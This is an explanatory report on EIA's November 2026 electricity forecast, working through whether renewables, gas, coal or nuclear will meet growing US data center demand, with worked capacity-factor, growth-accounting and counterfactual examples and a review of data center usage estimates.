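# Which Power Sources Will Meet US Data Center Demand: EIA's November 2026 Forecast

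## How US electricity is counted, and what it means to "meet" new demand

US electricity use is growing, partly because companies are building large data centers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency within the Department of Energy, publishes a monthly forecast of energy supply, demand and prices that now runs through 2027. The November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that renewables will meet most of the growth in generation, while coal's share falls and natural gas's share stays near 40%.

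That answer covers all new demand in the country. EIA counts data centers in the commercial sector, as the research firm Enerdata points out in *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026 and 2027* (2026), and does not match any power source to them. EIA's sentence is about national totals, and whether it implies anything about data centers depends on what one means by "meet". In the trade press, Walton (2026) wrote of demand where EIA had written of generation, in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*. Solar and wind farms may run the new data centers, but a reader could easily conclude from Walton's wording that they will.

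### Capacity and generation

Capacity is the most electricity a plant can produce at one moment. For large plants, it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Generation is the electricity a plant actually produces over a period. For a whole country, it is usually measured in billion kilowatthours (BkWh), each equal to one terawatt-hour. A 1 GW plant running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 BkWh. Plants generate less than this because they stop for repairs, for lack of sun, or when their power isn't needed. A plant's capacity factor is its actual generation as a percentage of what it would generate at full capacity over the same period.

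For 2024, EIA reported a capacity factor of 23.4% for large solar farms and 59.7% for combined-cycle gas plants, which use the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. (The trade magazine North American Clean Energy quotes both figures in *As of August solar has been the largest source of new U.S. electrical generating capacity*.) Over an ordinary year that gives:

- 1 GW of solar: 8.76 × 0.234 = about 2.05 BkWh
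- 1 GW of combined-cycle gas: 8.76 × 0.597 = about 5.23 BkWh

Matching a year's output from one gigawatt of this kind of gas plant therefore takes roughly two and a half gigawatts of solar. A gigawatt of wind, running at 34.3% of capacity, produces 3.0 BkWh a year, and a gigawatt of nuclear, at 92.3%, produces 8.1 BkWh. Because of these differences, a list of new plants in gigawatts is a poor guide to where the electricity will come from. At the end of 2025, nuclear plants made up 7.7% of US capacity, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, but they produced about 18% of the year's electricity. Renewables other than hydropower made up 25.3% of capacity and produced about 19% of the electricity.

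Capacity factors also change from year to year. A solar farm's is limited by the weather, but a coal or gas plant's depends mostly on how often it is profitable to run. Coal's capacity factor rose from 42.6% in 2024 to 48.7% in 2025 (the latter from North American Clean Energy's *During the past year renewables battery storage added 61.3 GW in new capacity*), a year when gas prices rose sharply. "A gigawatt of gas" is especially imprecise because different kinds of gas plants run for very different amounts of time. Dividing gas output by gas capacity in the August edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives a capacity factor of about 40% for the whole gas fleet in 2025. This is well below the combined-cycle figure because the fleet includes peaking plants, which run only when demand is highest and typically have a capacity factor below 15%, according to EIA.

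### The order in which plants run

Supply on a grid must equal demand at every moment, so grid operators decide which plants run. They generally call on the cheapest plants first, according to EIA. They compare plants by the cost of producing one more kilowatthour, which is mainly fuel. This excludes the cost of building the plant, which the owner has already paid.

Wind and solar farms burn no fuel, so operators use them first whenever there is wind or sun. Nuclear plants have low fuel costs and cannot easily vary their output, so they run almost continuously. Coal and combined-cycle gas plants usually follow, and the peaking plants come last. But operators turn wind and solar farms down when the power lines out of a region are full, and they may keep a coal unit running overnight when power prices are low, because restarting it is slow and expensive.

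Whether coal or gas is the cheaper fuel for generating electricity can change within months. A typical combined-cycle plant needs roughly 7,000 British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) of gas to make a kilowatthour, and an older coal plant needs about 10,500 Btu of coal. In EIA's August tables, power plants paid an average of $6.57 per million Btu for gas in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.88 in the second, while coal stayed at $2.42. The cost of gas per kilowatthour therefore fell from about 4.6 cents to 2.0 cents, dropping below the 2.5 cents for coal. These are national averages, and which fuel is cheaper varies by grid.

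When a data center switches on, wind and solar farms are normally already producing as much as the weather allows, so the next plant in the order raises its output. This is usually a gas or coal plant, but sometimes a hydropower reservoir or a battery. Over several years, the sources that meet the new demand may be different, because companies that expect more demand build new plants and delay closing old ones.

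### Two totals

In its November outlook, EIA expects the US to generate 4,539 BkWh of electricity in 2026, including almost 4,390 BkWh from the electric power sector, which consists of utilities and independent companies whose main business is selling power. The rest comes from plants that factories and some commercial sites run for themselves, often to make heat as well as electricity. EIA's August forecast broke generation down into 4,353 BkWh from the power sector, 138 from industrial plants and 17 from commercial ones. The national and power sector totals both exclude rooftop solar and other systems smaller than one megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt), which EIA estimates separately at 105 BkWh for 2026.

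EIA's published percentages appear to be shares of power-sector generation, although EIA describes them as shares of "total U.S. generation". In the August tables, the power sector's gas plants produced 1,702 of its 4,275 BkWh in 2025, or 39.8%, which matches the 40% in the outlook. EIA's *Electricity in the United States*, which counts all US plants of a megawatt or more, puts gas at 41% for the same year. Its total includes the plants that factories and commercial sites run, which raise the gas share because gas makes up more than half their capacity. For the other main sources, the two methods round to the same number. *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026), which EIA published in January, also presents its shares alongside the power-sector total.

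The discrepancy is only one percentage point, but the sector boundary behind it could matter more as data centers install their own plants. If an independent power company operates gas turbines next to a data center and sells it the output, EIA's definition places those turbines in the electric power sector. If the data center's owner operates the same turbines, they would seem to count as commercial plants, which the published shares exclude. Commercial plants generate little electricity so far. EIA's August forecast has them producing 19 BkWh in 2027, less than half a percent of the national total.

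Generation is also larger than use. Line losses and gaps in the data came to 247 BkWh in 2025. Supplying one kilowatthour at a customer's meter therefore took about 1.06 kilowatthours of generation on average, so comparisons between a data center's consumption and a plant's output need to account for the difference.

### Shares and amounts

A source's share of generation falls whenever its output grows more slowly than the total, even if that output is rising. In a hypothetical grid, gas supplies 40 of 100 units of electricity one year and 43 of 110 the next. Its output has risen, but its share has fallen from 40% to about 39%.

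In EIA's August forecast, for example, gas generation rises by 73 BkWh, or about 4%, between 2025 and 2027, while its share falls slightly from 39.8% to 39.7%. Both shares round to 40%, so the published shares show no change. Rounding can hide large amounts of generation, because one percentage point of the power sector's 2026 total is about 44 BkWh, the yearly output of five or six one-gigawatt nuclear reactors.

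### Three meanings of "meeting" demand

Growth accounting compares each source's change in output with the change in total generation. EIA's statement about renewables is an example, since it compares two increases. The method needs only two years of data and a subtraction, so anyone can check the result, but it doesn't show what caused the changes. In the first quarter of 2026, according to EIA's August tables, the power sector generated 17.8 BkWh more than a year earlier, and hydropower output rose by 13.9 BkWh. By growth accounting, hydropower "met" 78% of the growth. But the dams generated more because they had more water, which they would have had without any new data centers.

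Growth accounting also understates the contribution of batteries. EIA records storage as negative generation because charging a battery takes more electricity than it later returns. A battery therefore slightly reduces the total, even when it stores solar power for the evening, when a data center needs electricity as much as it does at noon.

A counterfactual is an estimate of what each source would have generated without the data centers. The difference between that estimate and actual output is the generation the data centers caused. Anyone who wants to know how data centers affect emissions, or whether they are keeping a coal plant open, needs this number. It is also the hardest to get, because nobody can observe the country without its data centers. It has to come from a model, so it depends on assumptions about which power plants companies would otherwise have built and closed.

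People also use "meet" for power that a consumer buys by contract or gets from a plant on its site. EIA notes that large consumers can buy directly from independent power producers, and a technology company that signs such a deal with a wind farm may well say that wind powers its data center. The contract settles who pays whom but doesn't direct the current, so a data center on a shared grid draws on the same mix of power as its neighbors. Some contracts finance a plant that would not otherwise exist, while others take over the output of an old plant, whose former customers then have to buy elsewhere. A plant on the site does physically supply the data center, although many such sites would still need the grid when their own turbines are down for repair.

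A hypothetical grid with four sources shows how much the answers can differ. In year 1 it generates 100 units of electricity. In year 2 new data centers add 10 units of demand, and no other demand changes. That year, developers also finish solar farms that produce 10 units, which they had started building before anyone proposed the data centers. The data centers' owners sign a contract for 10 units a year from the grid's existing nuclear plant.

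| Source | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 without data centers | Growth accounting | Counterfactual | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Solar | 10 | 20 | 20 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas | 40 | 42 | 38 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| Coal | 30 | 28 | 22 | −2 | +6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 100 | +10 | +10 | 10 |

By growth accounting, solar met all the new demand, because its output rose by 10 units, as much as the total. By contract, the data centers run on nuclear power, although the nuclear plant produced no more than before. By the counterfactual measure, coal and gas met the demand. Without the data centers, the new solar farms would have pushed coal down to 22 units and gas to 38. With the data centers, coal fell only to 28 and gas rose. In the counterfactual sense, coal supplied more of the data centers' power than any other source, even though its output declined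 from year 1 to year 2.

The counterfactual result depends on the assumption that developers would have built every solar farm even without the data centers. If they built half of the farms only because they expected the data centers, then without the data centers solar would have produced 15 units, gas perhaps 40 and coal 25. Of the data centers' 10 units, 5 would then come from solar, 2 from gas and 3 from coal. Solar's share of the new load rises from zero to half, even though the generation figures for both years are the same under either assumption.

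## What EIA forecast in November 2026, and how

EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (STEO) contains one forecast, with one figure for each source in each year. EIA publishes no estimate of what power plants would generate without the data centers, so anyone using the STEO to see which sources meet new demand has to compare one year with another. The result depends on how EIA produces the figures and in how much detail it reports them.

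### How EIA forecasts demand

EIA starts its forecast with customers and turns to power plants later. *Estimating Re-fitting Frequencies for Short-term Energy Models* (2019), an EIA presentation on maintaining the models, includes a diagram of the whole system. A model of supply and demand for all kinds of energy is at the center. It uses weather forecasts from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, an outside firm's forecast of the US economy, and the results of separate models of oil, gas and electricity supply. In 2019 the system contained more than 440 statistical equations. The economic forecast depends partly on the energy forecast, because EIA enters its own energy prices into S&P Global's model of the economy and uses the results.

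EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook Retail Electricity Sales Module* (2023) sets out the demand equations as they stood in January 2023. EIA forecasts sales separately for homes, commercial customers, industry and transportation. It does this for each of the nine Census divisions, treating Alaska and Hawaii apart from the other Pacific states. In the commercial sector, where EIA counts data centers, daily sales in each area depend on six variables:

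- the price of electricity for commercial customers
- the consumer price index
- disposable income
- private-sector employment
- cooling degree days
- heating degree days

Degree days measure how far a day's average temperature is from 65°F. A day that averages 80°F counts as 15 cooling degree days, and a day that averages 50°F counts as 15 heating degree days. These weather variables clearly affect commercial sales in every area. Employment affects them in most areas, while price usually has no significant effect.

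None of the six variables measures data centers. According to the documentation, the commercial sector uses electricity mainly for cooling, heating, ventilation and lighting, and the rest for restaurant kitchens, refrigeration and office equipment. Jobs and weather are sensible predictors of electricity use in offices and shops, but poor ones for data centers, which employ few people for the power they use and run day and night all year.

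Most of the sales equations also include a term for earlier sales, which carries some recent growth into the forecast, but the effect fades. Suppose that next month's sales depend on this month's with a coefficient of 0.5, and that a new data center raises sales 10 units above the level that jobs and weather explain. The equation then predicts 5 extra units next month, 2.5 the month after, and so on toward zero, even though the data center is still running.

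EIA's analysts can correct for such things by hand. Most equations have "add factors", amounts that an analyst adds to the result when the model misses something. The documentation gives long power outages and extreme weather as examples. EIA's 2026 forecasts for Texas suggest that analysts adjust for data centers in a similar way. After the state's governor announced a pause on new data center development on August 3, EIA cut its forecast of growth in Texas's load in 2027 from 14% to 6%. No plausible change in jobs or weather could have caused that in a month, so the adjustment must have come from the analysts or from equations newer than the 2023 documentation. Either way, the forecast includes some assumption about data centers, but the published sales figures combine their demand with all other commercial demand.

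Even the boundary between the commercial and industrial sectors is unreliable. EIA notes that utilities sometimes move customers between the two categories based on how much electricity they use, regardless of their business, so a large data center could appear in the industrial figures. If a data center generates its own power, EIA handles that part of its use in the supply model, outside retail sales.

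The 2026 figures largely reflect what has already happened, because EIA finished the November forecast on November 5, ten months into the year. For the latest months, before its own survey data arrive, EIA estimates sales partly from weekly output figures published by the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association. The 2027 figures depend much more on the equations and on the analysts' judgment.

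### How EIA divides generation among sources

Forecast sales then go into the electricity supply model, which calculates load and generation. EIA reports sales by Census division, but this model uses grid regions. EIA's regional generation table has eleven in the contiguous states, including the territories of PJM, which operates the grid from the mid-Atlantic to parts of the Midwest, and ERCOT, which serves most of Texas. A region's load equals its own generation plus the electricity it receives from its neighbors, minus what it sends them.

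In the 2019 diagram, the supply model is UPLAN, a commercial program that simulates power markets. Such programs simulate the order in which grid operators call on plants in each region. Wind and solar output depends largely on the weather and the number of wind and solar farms. Fuel prices mainly affect how the remaining generation is split between gas and coal.

EIA uses the plant openings and closures that power companies report to it, so the model doesn't have to calculate which plants to build. EIA makes its projections to 2050 with a separate system, the National Energy Modeling System. According to EIA's *Handbook of Energy Modeling Methods* (2024), that system's supply modules rely heavily on optimization, which searches for the best solution within set limits, while the short-term modules rely mainly on statistics.

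Taking the companies' plans as given is reasonable for a forecast that ends in December 2027, since most large plants that will open by then are already under construction. But it limits what we can learn from the forecast about data centers. In the model, more demand makes existing plants run harder, but it doesn't add a solar farm or postpone a coal plant's closure unless a company has already reported that decision or an analyst adjusts for it. If EIA removed the data centers from the model and changed nothing else, the wind and solar farms would stay, and most of the reduction would fall on gas and coal. That would result from the assumption about new plants, much as in the hypothetical grid with four sources.

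The model balances supply and load for a whole region and does not pair plants with customers, so it contains no figure for the electricity that went from solar farms to data centers.

### Total generation

EIA forecasts growth of 2.7% for the electric power sector in 2026, to almost 4,390 BkWh, and a further 1.2% in 2027. That implies an increase of 168 BkWh, from about 4,275 in 2025 to 4,443 in 2027. The national total rises by 170 BkWh, from 4,425 to 4,595, so the choice of total makes little difference when accounting for growth.

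EIA describes growth in generation as "slightly" slower in 2027, although the rate is less than half that of 2026. In 2026, growing commercial demand and a hot summer both increased generation. According to the September edition, the summer had 5% more cooling degree days than the ten-year average. For 2027, EIA expects commercial and industrial demand to keep rising, but it also expects a milder summer, when homes will need less air conditioning. A weaker economy doesn't explain the slowdown, since in October EIA expected economic growth to rise from 2.1% in 2026 to 2.6% in 2027. Slower growth in generation therefore doesn't mean that EIA expects data centers to stop growing.

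### Each source's share

The November electricity chapter gives shares for only some sources and years. The table below puts them next to the complete set from EIA's October overview.

| Source | 2025 (October) | 2026 (October) | 2027 (October) | November text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 40% | 40% | 39% | Close to 40% in 2026 and 2027 |
| Coal | 17% | 16% | 15% | 17% in 2025, 15% by 2027 |
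| Nuclear | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% on average |
| Hydropower | 6% | 6% | 6% | No figure |
| Wind | 11% | 11% | 12% | 11% in 2025, 12% by 2027 |
| Solar | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% in 2025, 8% in 2026, nearly 10% in 2027 |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 1% | No figure |

The two editions agree closely. The 39% for gas in 2027 is compatible with "close to 40%", since a share of 39.4% fits both descriptions. EIA's August tables put gas at 39.8% in 2025, so the fall to a published 39% could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, because shares from 38.5% to just under 39.5% all round to 39%. EIA warns that the values in its share table are rounded and may not match other tables in the same edition.

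Coal's share in 2026 is also near a rounding boundary. EIA expects the US to use 7% less coal in 2026 than in 2025. If coal generation falls in proportion, from about 727 BkWh to 676, it would be 15.4% of the 2026 total in the November forecast. That would round to 15%, a point below the October figure, even without an important change in the forecast.

Walton reports that renewables will supply "almost a quarter" of consumption in 2027. That matches the combined share of wind and solar, nearly 22% of generation, perhaps with small amounts from biomass and geothermal plants. Including hydropower would bring the renewable share to about 28%.

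### Growth accounting, 2025 to 2027

Multiplying October's shares by November's totals gives a rough output for each source. The fifth column of the next table shows how far each change could be off because EIA rounds its shares to whole numbers. The last column gives a second estimate by applying the yearly growth rates in EIA's September edition to the 2025 output. For gas, this estimate starts from the 1,702 BkWh in the August tables.

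| Source | 2025 (BkWh) | 2027 (BkWh) | Change | Range that rounding allows | Change at September's growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 1,710 | 1,733 | +23 | −21 to +66 | +51 |
| Coal | 727 | 666 | −60 | −104 to −17 | −98 |
| Nuclear | 770 | 800 | +30 | −13 to +74 | n/a |
| Hydropower | 257 | 267 | +10 | −34 to +54 | n/a |
| Wind | 470 | 533 | +63 | +19 to +107 | +58 |
| Solar | 299 | 400 | +101 | +57 to +144 | +128 |
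| Other | 43 | 44 | +2 | n/a | n/a |
| Total | 4,275 | 4,443 | +168 | n/a | n/a |

Half a percentage point of 2027 generation is 22 BkWh, about as much as the apparent change in gas, so the rounded shares alone are too imprecise to show whether gas output rises or falls. With the more precise 2025 figure of 1,702 BkWh and a 2027 share between 38.5% and 39.5%, gas output would rise by 9 to 53 BkWh.

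The 30 BkWh increase for nuclear may be only an effect of rounding. If nuclear plants generated 785 BkWh in both years, their share of the total would be 18.4% in 2025 and 17.7% in 2027, both of which round to 18%. Flat nuclear output would fit EIA's remark that output from sources other than wind and solar will stay fairly flat or decrease.

Solar and wind generation is certain to rise, and new capacity gives another way to estimate by how much. EIA's table lists solar capacity of 123 GW in 2024, 152 GW in 2025, 183 GW in 2026 and 223 GW in 2027. If these are year-end figures and developers add capacity evenly through the year, average capacity was about 137.5 GW in 2025 and will be 203 GW in 2027. The extra 65.5 GW would generate about 134 BkWh, at 2.05 BkWh per gigawatt. The same calculation for wind gives 56 BkWh, from an extra 18.5 GW at 3.0 BkWh per gigawatt.

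This would take solar to about 433 BkWh in 2027, or 9.7% of the total, which is closer to the "nearly 10%" in the November text than October's 9% is. The calculation assumes new farms perform like the average farm in 2024 and that grid operators don't have to turn down a larger share of their output. Either assumption could be off by several percent.

The three estimates of combined growth in solar and wind generation are therefore 164 BkWh from the rounded shares, 186 BkWh from September's growth rates and 190 BkWh from capacity. Total generation grows by 168 BkWh, so solar and wind add about as much as the whole increase, and probably somewhat more, while coal generation shrinks by 60 to 100 BkWh.

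EIA writes that rising generation "is met primarily by increasing generation from renewable energy sources". It expects the combined output of gas, coal and nuclear plants to stay in line with 2025, so renewables supply nearly all of the net growth, more than "primarily" suggests. The rounded shares are consistent with this. Gas, coal and nuclear generate 75% of 4,275 BkWh in 2025 and 72% of 4,443 BkWh in 2027, which is about 3,200 BkWh in both years.

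One can also count only the sources that grow, which together have to supply the 168 BkWh of new generation and replace about 60 BkWh that coal plants no longer produce. Renewables contribute roughly three-quarters of this total and gas and nuclear most of the rest, so "primarily" is a fair description of renewables' role.

Both calculations cover all growth in generation, including electricity for air conditioners in the hot summer of 2026 and for new factories. They also combine regions with different sources of growth. In September, for example, EIA expected gas to drive the growth in PJM's generation in 2026 and solar to grow most in Texas and the Midwest. Solar output in Texas counts toward the national increase but does little to power a data center in Virginia.

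In 2026, total generation rises by about 115 BkWh, and solar and wind add 87 to 96 BkWh, depending on the method. In 2027, the total rises by only 53 BkWh, while solar and wind add 90 to 103 BkWh. Much of the case that renewables will meet all the growth over the two years comes from 2027, when EIA assumes a mild summer.

If a hotter summer raised generation growth in 2027 from 1.2% to 2.2%, gas and coal plants would have to produce nearly all of the additional 44 BkWh, and their combined output would no longer be flat. Solar and wind would still account for most of the two-year growth, between 77% and 90%.

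### Why cheaper gas adds so little gas generation

EIA expects the price that power plants pay for gas to fall by 19% in 2027, but it expects gas generation to barely change and gas's share of total generation to fall slightly.

Total generation grows by 53 BkWh in 2027. EIA expects coal use to fall by another 5%, which would cut coal generation by about 34 BkWh, so other sources have to produce about 87 BkWh more. But new solar and wind farms add 90 to 103 BkWh, and grids use their power before gas power. If nuclear and hydropower stay flat, gas output has to fall by roughly 3 to 16 BkWh. Most of gas's growth between 2025 and 2027 would then come in 2026, when demand rises faster.

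Cheaper gas shifts generation from coal plants to gas plants, but it does little to increase the total load that other sources leave to them. EIA names the lower gas price as one cause of coal's decline in 2027, along with new wind and solar capacity. If gas had stayed expensive, coal generation would probably have fallen less and gas generation would have fallen more.

The 19% also overstates how much competition between gas and coal changes. It compares yearly averages, and the 2026 average includes the first quarter, when winter storm Fern hit and gas was expensive. At the coal price and plant efficiencies given earlier, gas is the cheaper fuel below about $3.63 per million Btu. Its price was already well below that in the second quarter of 2026, so a low price in 2027 extends a shift toward gas that has largely happened.

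EIA forecasts a smaller change in the benchmark price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. In October it expected the price to average $3.48 in 2026 and $3.16 in 2027, a decline of 9%. It attributed the decline to high gas inventories, as growing production more than kept up with rising exports.

### Carbon dioxide emissions

In October EIA forecast that US energy-related carbon dioxide emissions would fall 1.4% in 2026, from 4,916 million metric tons in 2025 to 4,845 million, and another 0.1% in 2027, to 4,841 million. The figures cover all energy use, including cars and home heating.

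In the September edition, which forecast a slightly larger decline in emissions for 2026, EIA attributed the decline mainly to coal, with a smaller contribution from gasoline, diesel and other petroleum products. It expected emissions from coal and petroleum to keep falling in 2027, but it expected rising emissions from gas, largely from power plants, to offset most of that decrease. The October edition's lower share for gas in 2027 makes the rise in gas emissions less certain.

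By a rough calculation, changes at power plants could explain between two-thirds and all of the 75-million-ton decrease in national carbon dioxide emissions forecast from 2025 to 2027. Coal releases about 95 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu and gas about 53. At the plant efficiencies used above, that is roughly 1 kilogram per kilowatthour for coal and 0.37 for gas. If coal generation falls by 60 to 98 BkWh and gas generation rises by 23 to 51 BkWh, power plants would emit about 50 to 80 million tons less in 2027 than in 2025. Even after the forecast decrease, national emissions in 2027 would be 52 million tons higher than in 2024.

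## How much of the added demand comes from data centers

EIA's October forecast implies that the US will use about 160 BkWh more electricity in 2027 than in 2025. EIA names data centers as a main cause, but the STEO does not estimate their share of the growth. EIA's figures for commercial sales give a rough ceiling on that share, and outside estimates of data centers' electricity use help narrow the range.

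### What the sales figures contain

In April 2025, the STEO's national electricity table had no separate line for data centers. It had lines for sales to homes, commercial customers, industry and transportation, and one for "direct use", which covers power that commercial and industrial sites generate for themselves and some power that plants pass to neighboring sites without reporting the revenue.

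EIA infers how much data centers add to electricity demand from which customers and regions are using more. In January 2026, EIA called demand from large computing centers "the driving factor" in the growth it expected through 2027. In September, it cited both data centers and manufacturing as sources of growth. It expected the West South Central division, which includes Texas, to account for nearly 20% of the national growth in electricity sales in 2026 and nearly 40% in 2027.

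EIA's regional method is coarse, as a high-demand scenario based on its February forecast shows. In regions with a lot of data center development, EIA raised the growth rates for 2026 and 2027 by half, so a region growing at 4% a year would grow at 6%. It added one percentage point to the growth rates in all other regions. The scenario therefore represents data centers as faster growth across a whole region and doesn't list individual facilities or how much demand each would add.

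### Growth by sector

In October, according to Enerdata, EIA expected commercial electricity use to grow by 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027, after growing by 2.9% in 2025. It expected industrial use to grow by 1.2% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027, and total use by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. EIA's November electricity chapter gives no growth rates by sector, but its description of demand is consistent with the October forecast.

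The table below converts these rates into amounts using 2025 levels from Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026): 1,493 BkWh for commercial customers, 1,515 for homes and 4,195 in total. The industrial level is estimated from total sales, and growth for homes is total growth minus commercial and industrial growth.

| Sector | Use in 2025 (BkWh) | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 | Two-year change | Share of growth |
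|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1,493 | +55 | +43 | +99 | 61% |
| Industrial | about 1,040 | +13 | +28 | +41 | 25% |
| Homes, transportation and direct use | about 1,660 | +25 | −3 | +21 | 13% |
| Total | 4,195 | +92 | +69 | +161 | 100% |

If all the commercial growth came from data centers, they would account for about 99 BkWh, or 61% of the total. In September, EIA attributed similar shares of sales growth to commercial customers, 63% in 2026 and 56% in 2027.

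The 99 BkWh is only a rough ceiling on data centers' growth. If offices and shops use less electricity, perhaps through more efficient lighting, data centers could grow by more than the whole commercial sector does. Some of their growth could also appear in other lines of the table, because utilities classify some large customers as industrial and because direct use includes power from a data center's own turbines. But new restaurants, warehouses and hospitals also add to commercial sales, which would put data centers' growth below 99 BkWh.

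The ceiling has also changed considerably. According to Facilities Dive, EIA expected in May that commercial sales would grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 5.3% in 2027, or about 114 BkWh over the two years. By September, it expected growth of 3.3% and 2.7%, or about 91 BkWh. Most of the cut for 2027 came after Texas paused new data centers, when EIA lowered its 2027 forecast for West South Central sales by 39 BkWh in a single month. That reduction is nearly as large as the growth EIA expects in commercial sales nationwide in 2027. The forecast Reuters reported in July, before the pause, implied that total use would grow by 204 BkWh from 2025 to 2027, compared with about 161 BkWh in the October forecast.

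### The hot summer of 2026

Some of the growth in 2026 came from air conditioning and will probably not last. In August, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), electricity sales to homes were 7.9% higher than a year earlier and commercial sales were 5.1% higher, while industrial sales fell by 1.5%. Homes used about 12.3 BkWh more and commercial customers 7.3 BkWh more. Homes therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the net increase, and little of that share would have come from data centers.

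Forty-five states and the District of Columbia had more cooling degree days than in August 2025. Maryland had 72% more, and its sales rose by 12.8%, the third-largest increase of any state. The sales figure alone doesn't show how much of that increase came from data centers in the region and how much from hotter weather.

Hot weather raises commercial sales too, though less than it raises sales to homes. Seasonal changes in sales give an estimate of the ratio. In 2024, according to the April 2025 table, homes bought 112 BkWh more from July to September than from April to June, and commercial customers bought 53 BkWh more, or about 0.47 kilowatthours for each extra kilowatthour at home. If weather caused all of the increase in sales to homes in August 2026, then at that ratio it would also explain about 5.8 of the 7.3 BkWh of commercial growth. The ratio is crude because school terms, tourism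 and other things also change between spring and summer.

Over the full year the effect is smaller. In May, before the summer, EIA expected homes to use about 0.5% more electricity in 2026, an increase of 8 BkWh. October's figures imply an increase of about 25 BkWh, assuming that transportation and direct use barely change. If the hot summer accounts for the 17 BkWh difference, the same ratio gives about 8 BkWh of extra commercial demand. Commercial use would then have grown by about 47 BkWh instead of 55 in ordinary weather.

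EIA assumes a milder summer in 2027, which offsets some of that year's growth. If the milder weather reduces demand by the same 8 BkWh, growth from other causes is about 51 BkWh, compared with the forecast net increase of 43 BkWh. The slowdown in commercial growth from 3.7% to 2.8% could therefore be entirely due to weather. The two-year total of 99 BkWh needs little correction because most of the weather effect cancels out by 2027.

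### EIA's surveys of data centers

Better data would have to come from the data centers themselves, and EIA has been trying to collect it for years. It ran a pilot study of 50 data center buildings as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that the agency could not publish valid statistics for data centers without a high-quality list of them and the industry's cooperation.

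In 2024 EIA used emergency authority to start surveying cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are a specialized kind of data center. Laila Kearney of Reuters reports that the survey stopped after two mining companies sued, arguing that it was rushed and invasive.

EIA took a slower approach in 2026, launching three voluntary pilot surveys on March 25. It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA identified 196 companies with data centers in these places and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, the building, the servers and the cooling system.

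In an April 9 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA Administrator Tristan Abbey wrote that the pilots would also cover on-site power plants and power usage effectiveness, which is a data center's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. To reduce the burden on companies, EIA planned to ask each location only some of the questions. Abbey expected responses by May, followed by a second round in at least three more states, with both rounds finished by the end of September.

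EIA does not appear to have published the pilot's response rate or results. Even complete results would not give a total for Texas or Virginia, because a company with ten data centers could report on only one. Abbey wrote in the letter that the pilot was meant to test questions for a mandatory national survey and that its data would not be official statistics.

On November 27, EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers of one megawatt or more, to replace estimates of their power use with data from each facility. It expects about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027, so the first results will probably arrive too late to improve forecasts for most of that year.

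### Independent estimates

The most detailed national estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government lab in California. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect data centers to use 649 billion kWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Across their scenarios, the share ranges from 9.5% to 15.3%.

The estimate starts with the number of servers and other devices that the industry plans to buy and a model of how much electricity each device uses in a year. A simulation of the cooling systems then accounts for the types of data centers and their locations.

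Their report updates one that the laboratory published in 2024. The earlier report estimated that data centers used 176 BkWh in 2023, about 4.4% of US electricity, and forecast that they would use 325 to 580 BkWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12.0%. The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) summarized this forecast as a doubling or tripling by 2028.

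*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) counts buildings instead of equipment. It covers 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest class, with an average capacity of about 40 megawatts. From May 2024 to April 2025, these sites used at least 2.10% of the country's electricity, which is roughly 86 BkWh, or an average of nearly 10 GW. The figure is a minimum for all data centers because it leaves out smaller ones and any that opened later. In at least four states, however, hyperscale sites account for 10% or more of all electricity sold (Aldern, 2026, *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*).

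EIA's own long-term projections are much lower than the Berkeley estimate. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) reports that EIA projects data center servers will use 446 to 818 BkWh in 2050, excluding cooling and other equipment. If those added a third, EIA's low case would be about 595 BkWh, less than Smith and colleagues expect for 2030.

### Why the estimates differ

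Counting equipment avoids a serious problem with counting announced data centers, which may never be built, because companies rarely buy servers they don't intend to use. Planned purchases can still be delayed, and new servers may sit idle for months until a building or grid connection is ready. The result also depends on how much of their rated power the servers use. Servers rated at 1 GW in total would use 5.3 BkWh a year at 60% of their rated power and 7.0 BkWh at 80%.

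The Berkeley percentages also imply that electricity use outside data centers will grow a great deal. If 649 BkWh is 11.8% of US electricity use in 2030, the total would be about 5,500 BkWh. EIA's October growth rates put the total at about 4,360 BkWh in 2027, so it would then have to grow by 8% a year for three years, compared with the 1.6% EIA expects in 2027. Berkeley's estimate in BkWh is therefore more useful than its percentage for comparison with the STEO.

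Forecasts based on requests for grid connections tend to be higher still. A developer that wants to build one 500-megawatt data center may apply to five utilities and build wherever it can get power first. Adding up the utilities' lists would give 2,500 megawatts of new demand, five times the real amount. Developers may also request more capacity than they will initially need, or request connections for sites they hope to sell once connected.

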